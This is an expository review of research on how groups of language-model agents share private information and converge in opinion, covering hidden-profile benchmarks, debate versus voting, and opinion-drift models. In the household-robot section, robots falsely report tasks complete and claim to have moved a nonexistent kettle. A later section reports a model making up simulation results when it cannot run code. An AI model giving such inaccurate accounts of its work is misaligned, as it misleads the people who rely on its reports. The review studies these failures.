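Agents can share everything and still keep searching if some of them must test the option they think is worse. If one agent in Zollman's complete network always tried B, the group would keep getting evidence about B and would eventually learn that it was better. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a related model in which agents sometimes try the option that has done worse so far. The cycle performed better than the complete network when agents did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. Zollman points out in a 2025 review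 that such exploration is a public good, because everyone benefits from the evidence but only the explorer gives up the option that looks better. Self-interested agents may therefore explore too little, but a designer who controls the agents can assign some of them to do it.

Protection against liars has a different drawback, because several agents must observe the same thing. Thirty robots that each explore a separate room can cover thirty rooms. If one robot might lie and three must check each room, the group can cover only ten rooms in the same time.

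## Do language-model agents pool what each of them has seen?

When thirty robots each explore one of thirty rooms, they gain from dividing the work only if each tells the others what it found. Since 1985, psychologists have studied whether people share what they know, using tasks in which no member of a group knows enough to choose well alone. AI researchers have adapted these tasks for language-model agents, and have also tested such agents on household chores, medical cases and disaster response.

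### Hidden profiles in human groups

In a *hidden profile*, the evidence everyone shares favours a wrong option, while the pooled evidence favours the right one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In one version, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. B therefore looked better than A to each student, although the group together held every fact.

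When every student had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When each student had read only a part, 18% of 38 groups did, even though the experimenters had warned them that others might have different information. Discussion did not correct first impressions, as 23% of the partly informed students preferred A before they talked and 19% did afterwards.

Probability explains part of this. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that favour the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is usually the wrong one.

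In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 studies of this kind. Groups discussed far more shared than unshared information. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) recounts that they were also much less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had complete information. The correlation between how much of the unshared information came out and decision quality is 0.56, so differences in pooling account statistically for about 31% of the variation in that quality. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson found that groups of three talked more about shared than unshared information, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

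Sharing somewhat more information may still not improve a group's decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five people choose a host city for a sporting event. In 70 of the groups, the language model GPT-4o acted as facilitator. It posted a message every 90 seconds and was instructed to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep a tally of pros and cons. These groups shared more information than groups without a facilitator, but their decisions were not significantly better.

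### The same test for language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a driveway and some walking trails lead to North Hill, although a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't:

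- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, so the leaders should drive to North Hill. The facts in each pair are complements, so a leader who knows only that a truck was heading for the tunnel has little reason to think the truck matters.

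GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. The low accuracy before discussion therefore results from how the tasks were selected, but the selection doesn't prevent agents from doing well after discussion.

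Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. On average, agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Agents that each had some of the facts and then discussed the question chose correctly 30.1% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 98% with all the facts and 67% after discussion.

People also struggled with these tasks. In a small study using three of the tasks, people were right 60% of the time when given all the facts, and 38% of the time after a discussion in which the facts were split among them. GPT-4.1 scored 73% and 23% on the same three tasks.

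Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, found a similar gap when they ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model released in 2026. Groups chose correctly in 95% of tasks when every agent had all the facts, but in only 43% when the facts were split among the agents, even after they took turns speaking. The closed models they tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were older, so these results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

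Pooling can break down in several ways. An agent may fail to *mention* a fact that only it knows, or to *ask* for a fact it lacks. It may fail to *ground* its message by reporting something it has not observed. The agents may also have all the facts but fail to *use* them.

Stronger models are much better at using the facts they have. In Babu and colleagues' tests, groups with all the facts chose correctly 36% of the time when they ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and more than 90% of the time when they ran the best models. Models have improved less at pooling facts through discussion. Qwen2.5-32B scored 91% with all the facts but only 30% after discussing facts that were split among the agents.

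### Facts that nobody mentions

Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to combine them. The table shows how often agents then chose correctly.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have disclosed | 24% | 71% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts for two rounds, then vote | 80% | 73% |
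| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 93% | 98% |

Once all the facts were shared, both models nearly always found the right option, so the main failure was that agents did not mention them. The size of the improvement for Gemini-2.5-Flash is less certain, because the 17% may reflect an unusually hard selection of tasks. On the full set of 65 tasks, it scored 55% after ordinary discussion.

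Exchanging facts and doubts is the more realistic remedy, because agents with a lot of information cannot disclose all of it. In each of the two rounds, every agent gives one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Agents that offered only one or two facts at a time were right 80% of the time, so agents can share what the group needs in short messages if they choose the contents well. This is evidence against the objection that agents left so much unsaid because the benchmark's standard instructions limited each reply to one or two sentences.

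Other changes helped less. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might have different information raised their score from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Longer discussions did not reliably help, as the score was 11% after five rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20. Adding one agent with instructions to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. Dissent may bring out new facts in a group that would otherwise agree too soon, but disrupt a group whose members are already sharing what they know.

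Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1 agents were right 51% of the time in groups of three, 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. Some decline would occur even if agents behaved the same way in groups of every size, because the instructions for generating tasks required every unshared fact to be necessary for the right answer. If each agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, the chance that all the facts will be mentioned is 51% with three agents but only 21% with seven. The groups also faced different tasks, with only five for groups of seven, so the figures don't isolate the effect of group size.

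### Getting agents to ask

An agent cannot easily tell which of its facts the others lack, but another agent or a program can ask. Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, uses a controller that decides after each message what the group should do next:

1. Every agent reports a probability for each possible answer.
2. The controller checks how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, and whether the last message added a new fact or repeated an old one. It also checks whether the group became confident early without much new evidence.
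3. It chooses a request. An agent may have to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a fact that nobody has mentioned, or give the facts that best separate the options.
4. Requests about disagreement go to the agent whose belief is furthest from the group's average. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least.

The controller is not told which facts are private, so it treats silence and disagreement as signs that an agent may be holding back information. The agents vote at the end.

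Across 12 models, groups chose correctly in 26% of tasks when the agents took turns, and in 83% when a controller with fixed rules chose what to ask them. A language model as controller scored 80%, and a small trained network scored 77%. With the fixed rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 43% to 100%. Accuracy fell most without the requests to quiet agents for their most telling facts, and it also fell substantially without the requests for unmentioned facts. Asking agents to explain their disagreements made the least difference.

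Consilience also includes a statistical check on the controller. The system tries each possible request in a separate copy of the discussion, then scores the results by a weighted sum of uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and similar measures. If the controller's choice scores worse than the best alternative by more than a threshold, the system replaces that choice. Earlier discussions determine the threshold, so that the controller's choice passes in any given round with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

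This guarantee covers the score, not whether the answer is correct, and it applies to one round at a time rather than to a whole discussion. The check seems to add little accuracy, since the fixed rules averaged 82% on the same 12 models without it. The two averages may not cover exactly the same tasks, because the check needs some discussions for calibration, but most of the improvement evidently comes from asking for the right things.

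For 11 of the 12 models, the best controller did at least as well as giving every agent all the facts, which averaged 70%. This doesn't show that splitting up the evidence helps, because the agents with all the facts voted without discussion, while the others could hear challenges and reconsider. On a second benchmark, about group travel, agents with all the facts scored 37% without discussion, and agents with split facts scored 50% just by taking turns. A fairer comparison would let the fully informed agents talk too.

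Some models fail to send a question even when the procedure calls for one, as Gemma-4-E4B often did in Chu and Shen's lookup task. A program that always sends the question would prevent this failure in any model.

### Two robots that talk about things neither has seen

HiddenBench gives its agents true statements to pass on, but robots have to form their own from what they observe. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür studied this with the two household robots that start in different rooms and keep separate maps. One has four legs and the other is a humanoid. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or pour things or switch them on and off, so the robots often depend on each other.

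The researchers compared robots that could not communicate with robots that could send messages in plain language. In one version, sending a message used up a robot's turn to act. In another, a robot could attach a message to any action without using an extra turn. The researchers either told the robots to write sparingly or encouraged them to write more.

To measure how far the robots' world models matched, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür defined two sets for each robot. *V* contains everything the robot has seen, including rooms and furniture. *B* contains everything in *V* plus anything that its partner has named in a message. The overlap between two sets is the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

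observation overlap = |*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂| / |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂|

belief overlap = |*B*₁ ∩ *B*₂| / |*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂|

The contribution of dialogue is the second figure minus the first. Suppose robot 1 has seen a counter, a cup and an apple, and robot 2 has seen the same counter, a sofa and a lamp. They have seen one of the five items in common, an overlap of 0.2. If robot 1 mentions the apple, the belief overlap rises to 0.4, so dialogue has added 0.2.

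The next table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A conflict means that both robots, planning at the same moment, chose the same action on the same target. The last column gives the contribution of dialogue, excluding mentions of things neither robot had seen.

| Communication | Tasks completed | Conflicts | Messages per task | Observation overlap | Belief overlap | Dialogue's contribution, seen items only |
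|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Messages use a turn | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.51 | +0.19 |
| Same, with encouragement | 47% | 0% | 4.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | +0.17 |
| Free messages | 41% | 22% | 13.4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | +0.06 |
| Same, with encouragement | 39% | 1.4% | 19.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | +0.12 |

Talking almost eliminated conflicts but made the robots less successful. The turns spent on messages can't fully explain this, because robots that could send messages without using a turn did even worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also completed fewer tasks when messages used a turn, by 37 and 5 percentage points respectively.

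The direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size. The paper gives the number of tasks as 100 in one place and 80 in another, but no whole number of successes out of either total gives Sonnet's success rates of 0.706 and 0.529. Those rates do match 36 and 27 successes out of 51 tasks.

Robots can conflict less without succeeding more. Two silent robots that both go to fetch the same apple waste effort, but they still get it. Robots that divide the work rely on each other's reports, so a false report can leave part of the job undone. In several failed tasks, one robot announced that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped. This is consistent with the results, in which the share of individual goals they achieved fell only from 76% to 72%, while the share of tasks they fully completed fell much more.

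In one task, two robots had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then to a chair in the dining room, but the simulation contained no kettle. The first robot reported that it could not find a kettle, then accepted the second robot's claim to have moved it. When the second robot later wrote that it could not find the kettle either, the first corrected it and insisted that this stage was finished. They skipped the lamp and the backpack, and the first robot finally reported carrying the kettle to the dining room. The robots achieved none of their goals, although silent robots had achieved 83% of them.

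Dialogue worked well in another task, in which one robot put a toy pineapple on the kitchen counter and told its partner exactly where to put the toy food beside it. The pair achieved every goal with dialogue and a third of them without it.

When messages used a turn, the robots mentioned 511 items by name. Both robots had already seen 110 of these, and neither had seen 337 (66%). Only 59 (12%) were items that the sender had seen and the receiver had not. The 66% includes forecasts, so it is not a rate of false reports. For example, a robot may sensibly propose looking for a kettle that is named in its instructions but that neither robot has seen.

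Such mentions can lower or raise the overlap measure. If robot 1 in the earlier example mentions a kettle that neither robot has seen, the kettle enters robot 2's set but not robot 1's, and the belief overlap falls to 1/6. If robot 2 then repeats the claim, the kettle is in both sets and the overlap rises to 2/6, which is higher than before anyone spoke. Because the measure captures agreement rather than accuracy, two robots that share a false belief in a kettle can score as better aligned than two that say nothing.

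Leaving out the unseen items avoids this problem. Dialogue then raises the overlap by 0.19, to about 0.86, so the robots did exchange some real knowledge, as the theory predicts. But the overlap is still lower than the 0.92 that silent robots reached by exploring the house themselves.

The robots also showed something like the human preference for shared information. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured what share of the things a robot mentioned were new to its partner, and compared it with the same share for everything the robot had seen. The share was lower for mentions, by 8.5 percentage points when sending a message used a turn and by 23 points when it did not. When messages used a turn, plans accounted for most of the difference, which is partly reasonable because robots need to refer to things they both know to coordinate. When messages did not use a turn, the robots often repeated nearly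 identical status reports.

All three models date from 2024, so these results do not show whether current models ground their messages better. Changing the form of the messages could help regardless of the model. If a program copies the facts that an agent chooses to send, as in Chu and Shen's tests, the agent cannot invent a fact, though it can still choose the wrong one. For a household robot, the program could fill in an object's location from the robot's map and label anything the robot has not seen as a plan.

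### Right answers from an unreliable record

Agents often reuse what they have learned, so errors in it may matter later even when their first answer is correct. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, tested this with medical cases and disaster reports. They divided a reliable account of each case among several agents. In a disaster, for example, one agent might have the hospitals' information and another the transport authority's. After discussion, the agents answered a multiple-choice question and wrote down what they now knew. Wan and colleagues scored this record by how many true facts it kept and how many false ones it left out.

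When all the information was true, splitting it among the agents hurt the record much more than the answers. With GPT-4o, the record's score fell by about a third in both sets of medical cases, from 0.88 to 0.58 and from 0.89 to 0.58. Correct answers fell from 94% to 88% in one set and from 91% to 80% in the other. A question usually depends on only a few facts, so a group can answer it correctly even after losing many others.

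The main tests were harder because one agent received misleading evidence and the background shared by all the agents also contained false statements. Across seven models and three sets of cases, the agents answered 65% of the questions correctly, but their records scored 43%. The agents identified which of them had the misleading evidence 14% of the time. The hidden errors in these tests were therefore mostly planted falsehoods that survived discussion, rather than facts that nobody had mentioned.

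Stronger models gave better answers without keeping much better records. In one set of medical cases, Qwen3-8B answered 26% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 86%, but their records scored 0.32 and 0.33. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 82% correctly, and its records scored 0.45.

The agents seem to have reached right answers mostly by not relying on false facts, which appeared in more than 60% of their explanations for wrong answers but in fewer than 20% of those for right ones. To test a task that needs more of the record, Wan and colleagues asked for a full clinical plan instead of one answer in 100 medical cases where the answer had been right but the record still contained false information. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable account. The false information need not explain all 43, because two plans based on the same reliable account might sometimes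 differ as well.

The proposed remedy, ReGround, changes the order in which agents handle information. The agents first look for conflicts in their private evidence, then use the other agents' evidence to judge which source is less reliable. Next, they check the shared background one fact at a time, keep only what the trusted sources support, and answer from the corrected record. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same medical cases, ReGround raised the rate of identifying the misleading agent from 14% to 68%, the record's score from 0.45 to 0.82, and correct answers from 82% to 90%. All seven models improved on all three measures.

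The main tests suited ReGround because exactly one agent had misleading private evidence, and the method looks for one such agent. ReGround still raised performance from 45% to 61% when several agents had misleading evidence, and from 26% to 50% when the misleading information was spread across the agents.

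## Where do groups of language models end up when they exchange opinions?

Copies of one model often discuss a question that all of them can read in full, so none has separate evidence to offer. Ideal reasoners would already hold the belief they would reach by pooling their evidence, so they would have nothing to learn from each other. Real models may still become more accurate, because one can notice a mistake in another's reasoning, but they may become less accurate if they treat each other's opinions as new evidence.

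### Speed and destination

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had networks of 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started out for, against or neutral on the topic, and in every round it read its own last statement and those of its neighbours before writing a new one. The prompts specified how much weight agents should give their own views. A separate model scored each statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

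The DeGroot rule predicts how fast such agents should agree. Disagreement should halve every

ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds,

where λ₂ is again the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured closely matched this formula. In the bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

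The rule also predicts which opinion the agents should agree on, but its prediction matched the category of the final opinion (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. This is a weak test, because 20 starting opinions drawn evenly from three options usually average close to neutral, so the rule makes nearly the same prediction every time. A stronger test started groups with a large majority on one side. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could end up against it. On veganism, groups were instead biased in favour of it.

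Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this bias by fitting a formula to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control. In its simplest form, each agent's next opinion is

*λ*ₛ × its current opinion + *λ*ₙ × its neighbours' average + *λ*₀ × its first opinion + *λ*_b × *b*,

where the four weights add up to 1 and *b* is an opinion towards which all the agents drift. Including *b* reduced the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88%. Across models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, *λ*_b was between 0.17 and 0.37, but *λ*₀ never exceeded 0.04.

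If averaging with neighbours leaves the group's mean unchanged, the mean settles at

(*λ*₀ × starting mean + *λ*_b × *b*)/(*λ*₀ + *λ*_b).

For Gemma 3 on gun control, *λ*₀ is 0.0017 and *λ*_b is 0.1715, so *b* determines 99% of where the group ends up. The formula does not include the weight agents give to their neighbours' opinions. Listening to neighbours brings the agents' opinions closer together but hardly affects where the group ends up.

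Probine and colleagues caution that *b* may reflect the prompts or the way they scored opinions, as well as the model's training.

### How a small bias adds up

Suppose each round of discussion raises a group's average belief in some claim by two percentage points, whatever the agents currently think. The starting belief then affects only how long the group takes to reach certainty. A group that starts at 30% takes 35 rounds, and one that starts at 70% takes 15.

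Real biases usually change as beliefs change. If each round instead moves the group's belief 5% of the remaining distance toward 80%, the group settles at 80% wherever it starts. The term with *b* in Probine and colleagues' formula works this way.

Such a bias can arise just from putting beliefs into words. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model turned the speaker's number into a comment about a fictional policy, then read the comment and estimated how strongly it supported one side. A fixed rule moved the listeners' beliefs towards that estimate. The estimates correlated closely with the speakers' beliefs (0.94 to 0.97). Even so, groups of 20 easily persuaded agents, whose beliefs averaged 50% at the start, ended up with very different beliefs.

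| Model | Final consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% |

GPT-5.4's misreadings mostly cancelled out, while those of the last two models tended to go in one direction. Under the update rule, each message pulls a listener towards what it heard, and a second force pulls it back towards its starting belief. With the settings for easily persuaded agents, the first pull is 33 times as strong as the second, so a constant misreading of one percentage point in one direction would eventually move the consensus by about 33 points. With the settings that Akbar and colleagues used for stubborn agents in another test, the same misreading would move it by only 0.2 points.

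### Drifting towards false claims

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) let eight models revise their own beliefs. The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. In each test, the chat history showed the model giving its confidence in a claim, such as 35%. Another participant then gave a different number, and the model had to reply with only an updated number. Dhayalkar used 45 claims, 49 pairs of numbers and four wordings, plus controls in which nobody else gave an opinion, for 73,080 exchanges in total.

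Under the DeGroot rule, a model's new number must lie between its own earlier number and the other participant's. The new number fell outside that range in 22% to 68% of exchanges, depending on the model. Models also change their answers when they simply reconsider. After adjusting for this, 4% to 38% of updates still fell outside the range. When the two earlier numbers were at least 30 points apart, the models moved away from the other participant's number in 5% to 24% of cases.

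Models can be right to move outside the range of their starting opinions. Two independent sensors that each put the chance of a fault at 70% should both move to 84% when they compare readings. A model that apparently gave a 35% probability that water expands when it freezes should also move well above 35%, even if another model gives 20%. Comparing how the models' beliefs drifted on true and false claims is more revealing than checking whether they left the range.

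| Model | Average drift, true claims (points) | Average drift, false claims (points) | Did simulated groups come to believe false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.9 | +24.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | Usually |
| Gemma-3-4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | Usually |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |
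| Gemma-2-9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |

The last column comes from simulations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Running that many real models would have cost too much, so Dhayalkar fitted a formula to each model's measured responses and applied it to every agent. The two smallest models drifted upwards about equally on true and false claims, so they were agreeing with whatever claim they discussed.

Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B are harder to explain, because their average drift on false claims was slightly downward, yet 83% and 88% of their simulations ended in false belief. The drift averages cover 15 false claims and every pair of numbers, whereas the simulations used only two of those claims (that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains), and a group passes through only some of the possible beliefs. Groups of 12 real agents gave similar results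 on the same two claims, ending at 73% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 14% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The shape of the network explained almost none of the variation in the simulated groups' final average belief. This is compatible with Yazici and colleagues' finding that the network controls the speed of agreement. The wording of messages mattered much more. Groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents ended at an average belief of 30% when messages sounded certain and 61% when they sounded unsure.

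These results don't show how groups of frontier models would behave. All eight models are far smaller, and size did not predict the outcome among them, since groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents usually accepted false claims that groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents rejected. The agents also had no chance to reason or explain their numbers. Dhayalkar proves that a group will become confident in a false claim from any starting point if every exchange pushes belief upward, but a particular model may not have this bias. Dhayalkar suggests that designers check for it by testing a model in pairs on claims they know to be false.

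### Hidden anchors

If a model's own knowledge or habits keep pulling its opinion in one direction, we should be able to estimate the opinion it is being pulled towards. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tried this with groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for its top five diagnoses, then revised them over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 60% to 93%. The final probability was higher than any agent's starting estimate, which neither the DeGroot rule nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows.

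Pokharel and Dantu therefore gave each agent a hidden *anchor*, *b*ᵢ, and fitted this formula to the discussions:

new belief = *x*ᵢ + *α*(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + *β*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the agent's current belief, *x*ⱼ is its neighbour's belief, *α* is the strength of the neighbour's pull and *β*ᵢ is the strength of the anchor's pull. If every agent starts at 60% and has an anchor at 90% and *β*ᵢ = 0.34, they all reach 86% after five rounds.

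A formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits existing data better, so the researchers fitted it to two runs of each case and tested it by predicting the changes in a third. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average change, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Model | R² with anchors | R², DeGroot | R², Friedkin–Johnsen | Final diagnosis correct |
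|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 57% |

Anchors improved the average prediction only for Llama. The estimated pull toward the anchor was about equally strong in all three language models, but Llama's anchors typically lay 33 percentage points outside the range of the agents' starting beliefs, compared with 10 points for the other two. An agent whose anchor is close to its first opinion behaves much as the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and that DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot rule almost perfectly. Pokharel and Dantu note that the agents' initial opinions stayed in those dialogues, which may have helped the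 Friedkin–Johnsen and DeGroot models fit.

An anchor can pull agents towards the truth, as in the COVID case, or away from it. Llama had the clearest anchors but the least accurate diagnoses. The method also doesn't identify the source of this pull. The agents saw the symptoms again in every round, so an anchor might reflect medical knowledge, a tendency to favour certain diseases, or the effect of rereading the symptoms. With only five changes per run, the estimates of individual anchors are very uncertain.

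### Does debate improve accuracy?

Developers often have several copies of a model debate a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that most of the benefit comes from the vote. In its mathematical model, an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer and chooses each one with probability proportional to its tally. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for each answer it heard and for its own.

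Suppose five identical agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers they hear will be right. This brings the tallies to 6 and 4, which is still 60%. The general calculation is just as short. If an agent's belief in the right answer is *p*, its tallies add up to *n*, and it hears *k* answers that are each right with average probability *p*, then its expected new belief is

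(*np* + *kp*)/(*n* + *k*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. Its expected next value always equals its current value, but it can change a lot in a single debate. If all five agents happen to answer correctly, their belief rises to 80%, and if only one does, it falls to 40%.

Voting helps in this example, because the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the agents debate for one round first, the majority is right 67% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have seen the same answers and are more likely to make the same mistake.

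The result depends on three assumptions:

- The agents choose from a fixed list of answers.
- They count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a sound proof has no more influence than a guess.
- Each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. This holds if identical agents all hear one another, but it can fail in a ring or a line.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, since debate is meant to let agents judge each other's reasons. It also implies that the agents double count, because each round's answers partly reflect earlier ones.

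Choi and colleagues ran debates among five agents on seven benchmarks. Voting without debate scored higher on average than the best form of debate, by 76.9% to 73.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 72.4% to 69.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. The gap with Qwen came entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate scored 76%; on the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%. With three GPT-4 agents, three rounds of debate changed the score by less than two points on each of four benchmarks.

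A vote can do as well as a debate even if the agents' average accuracy changes. Choi and colleagues describe that average as essentially flat across rounds, but their figures include clear exceptions. On formal logic, Qwen's average fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. The larger drop seems to come before the first round they list. Qwen agents working alone answered 81% of arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 54% in the first listed round of debate. On a set of school maths problems, the figures were 87% and 77%. Llama's accuracy also fell on both sets of questions, so debate sometimes made these models less accurate.

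Debate can help if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight answers by confidence and tend to be more confident when they are right. In the five-agent example, if right answers count double, the expected belief after one round is 68%. If wrong answers count double instead, because the agents are more confident when wrong, it falls to 51%.

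*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief also rises if each agent forms its own critique of the debate and these critiques tend to favour the truth. Its training method aims to produce such critiques. The theorem may not apply to open-ended tasks. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no fixed list of answers to count.

Choi and colleagues found that when agents kept any answer matching the previous round's majority, they averaged 75% after five rounds, compared with 71% in ordinary debate. This was still slightly below the score for voting without debate.

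### When models make the same mistakes

Voting cancels out random errors but not shared ones, so using different models should help only if they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap is probably because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

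These percentages are not correlations, so they cannot go directly into the formula for the number of independent sources in a group. A third test does provide a correlation. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, ten models are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number of independent models may be higher, because the human ratings are subjective and any mistake in them looks like an error that the models share.

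Shared errors also affect systems in which one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

### Can language models update correctly?

Some of the drift in these experiments may come from poor reasoning about probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested single models on evidence where the correct belief could be calculated. In one test, a model had to identify an invented protein from eight possibilities. It received the prior probabilities, the likelihood of each experimental result and the results so far, then stated its updated beliefs and chose the next experiment.

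Without reasoning, all five models tested moved far from the correct beliefs after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. When the three newer models could reason before answering, their beliefs were almost exactly correct, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian's performance throughout.

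A harder version had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the results. When it could run Python, it came close to the correct beliefs and again matched the ideal agent.

This is a reason to doubt that Dhayalkar's results apply to agents that reason, because Dhayalkar's models had to reply with a number immediately. But Filbry and colleagues told their models how likely each result was under each hypothesis. An agent that hears "I'm 80% sure" isn't given those figures, and it can't work out by arithmetic alone whether the speaker is a copy that has read the same page. A more direct test would repeat Dhayalkar's exchanges with reasoning turned on, and vary whether the other participant has seen anything new.
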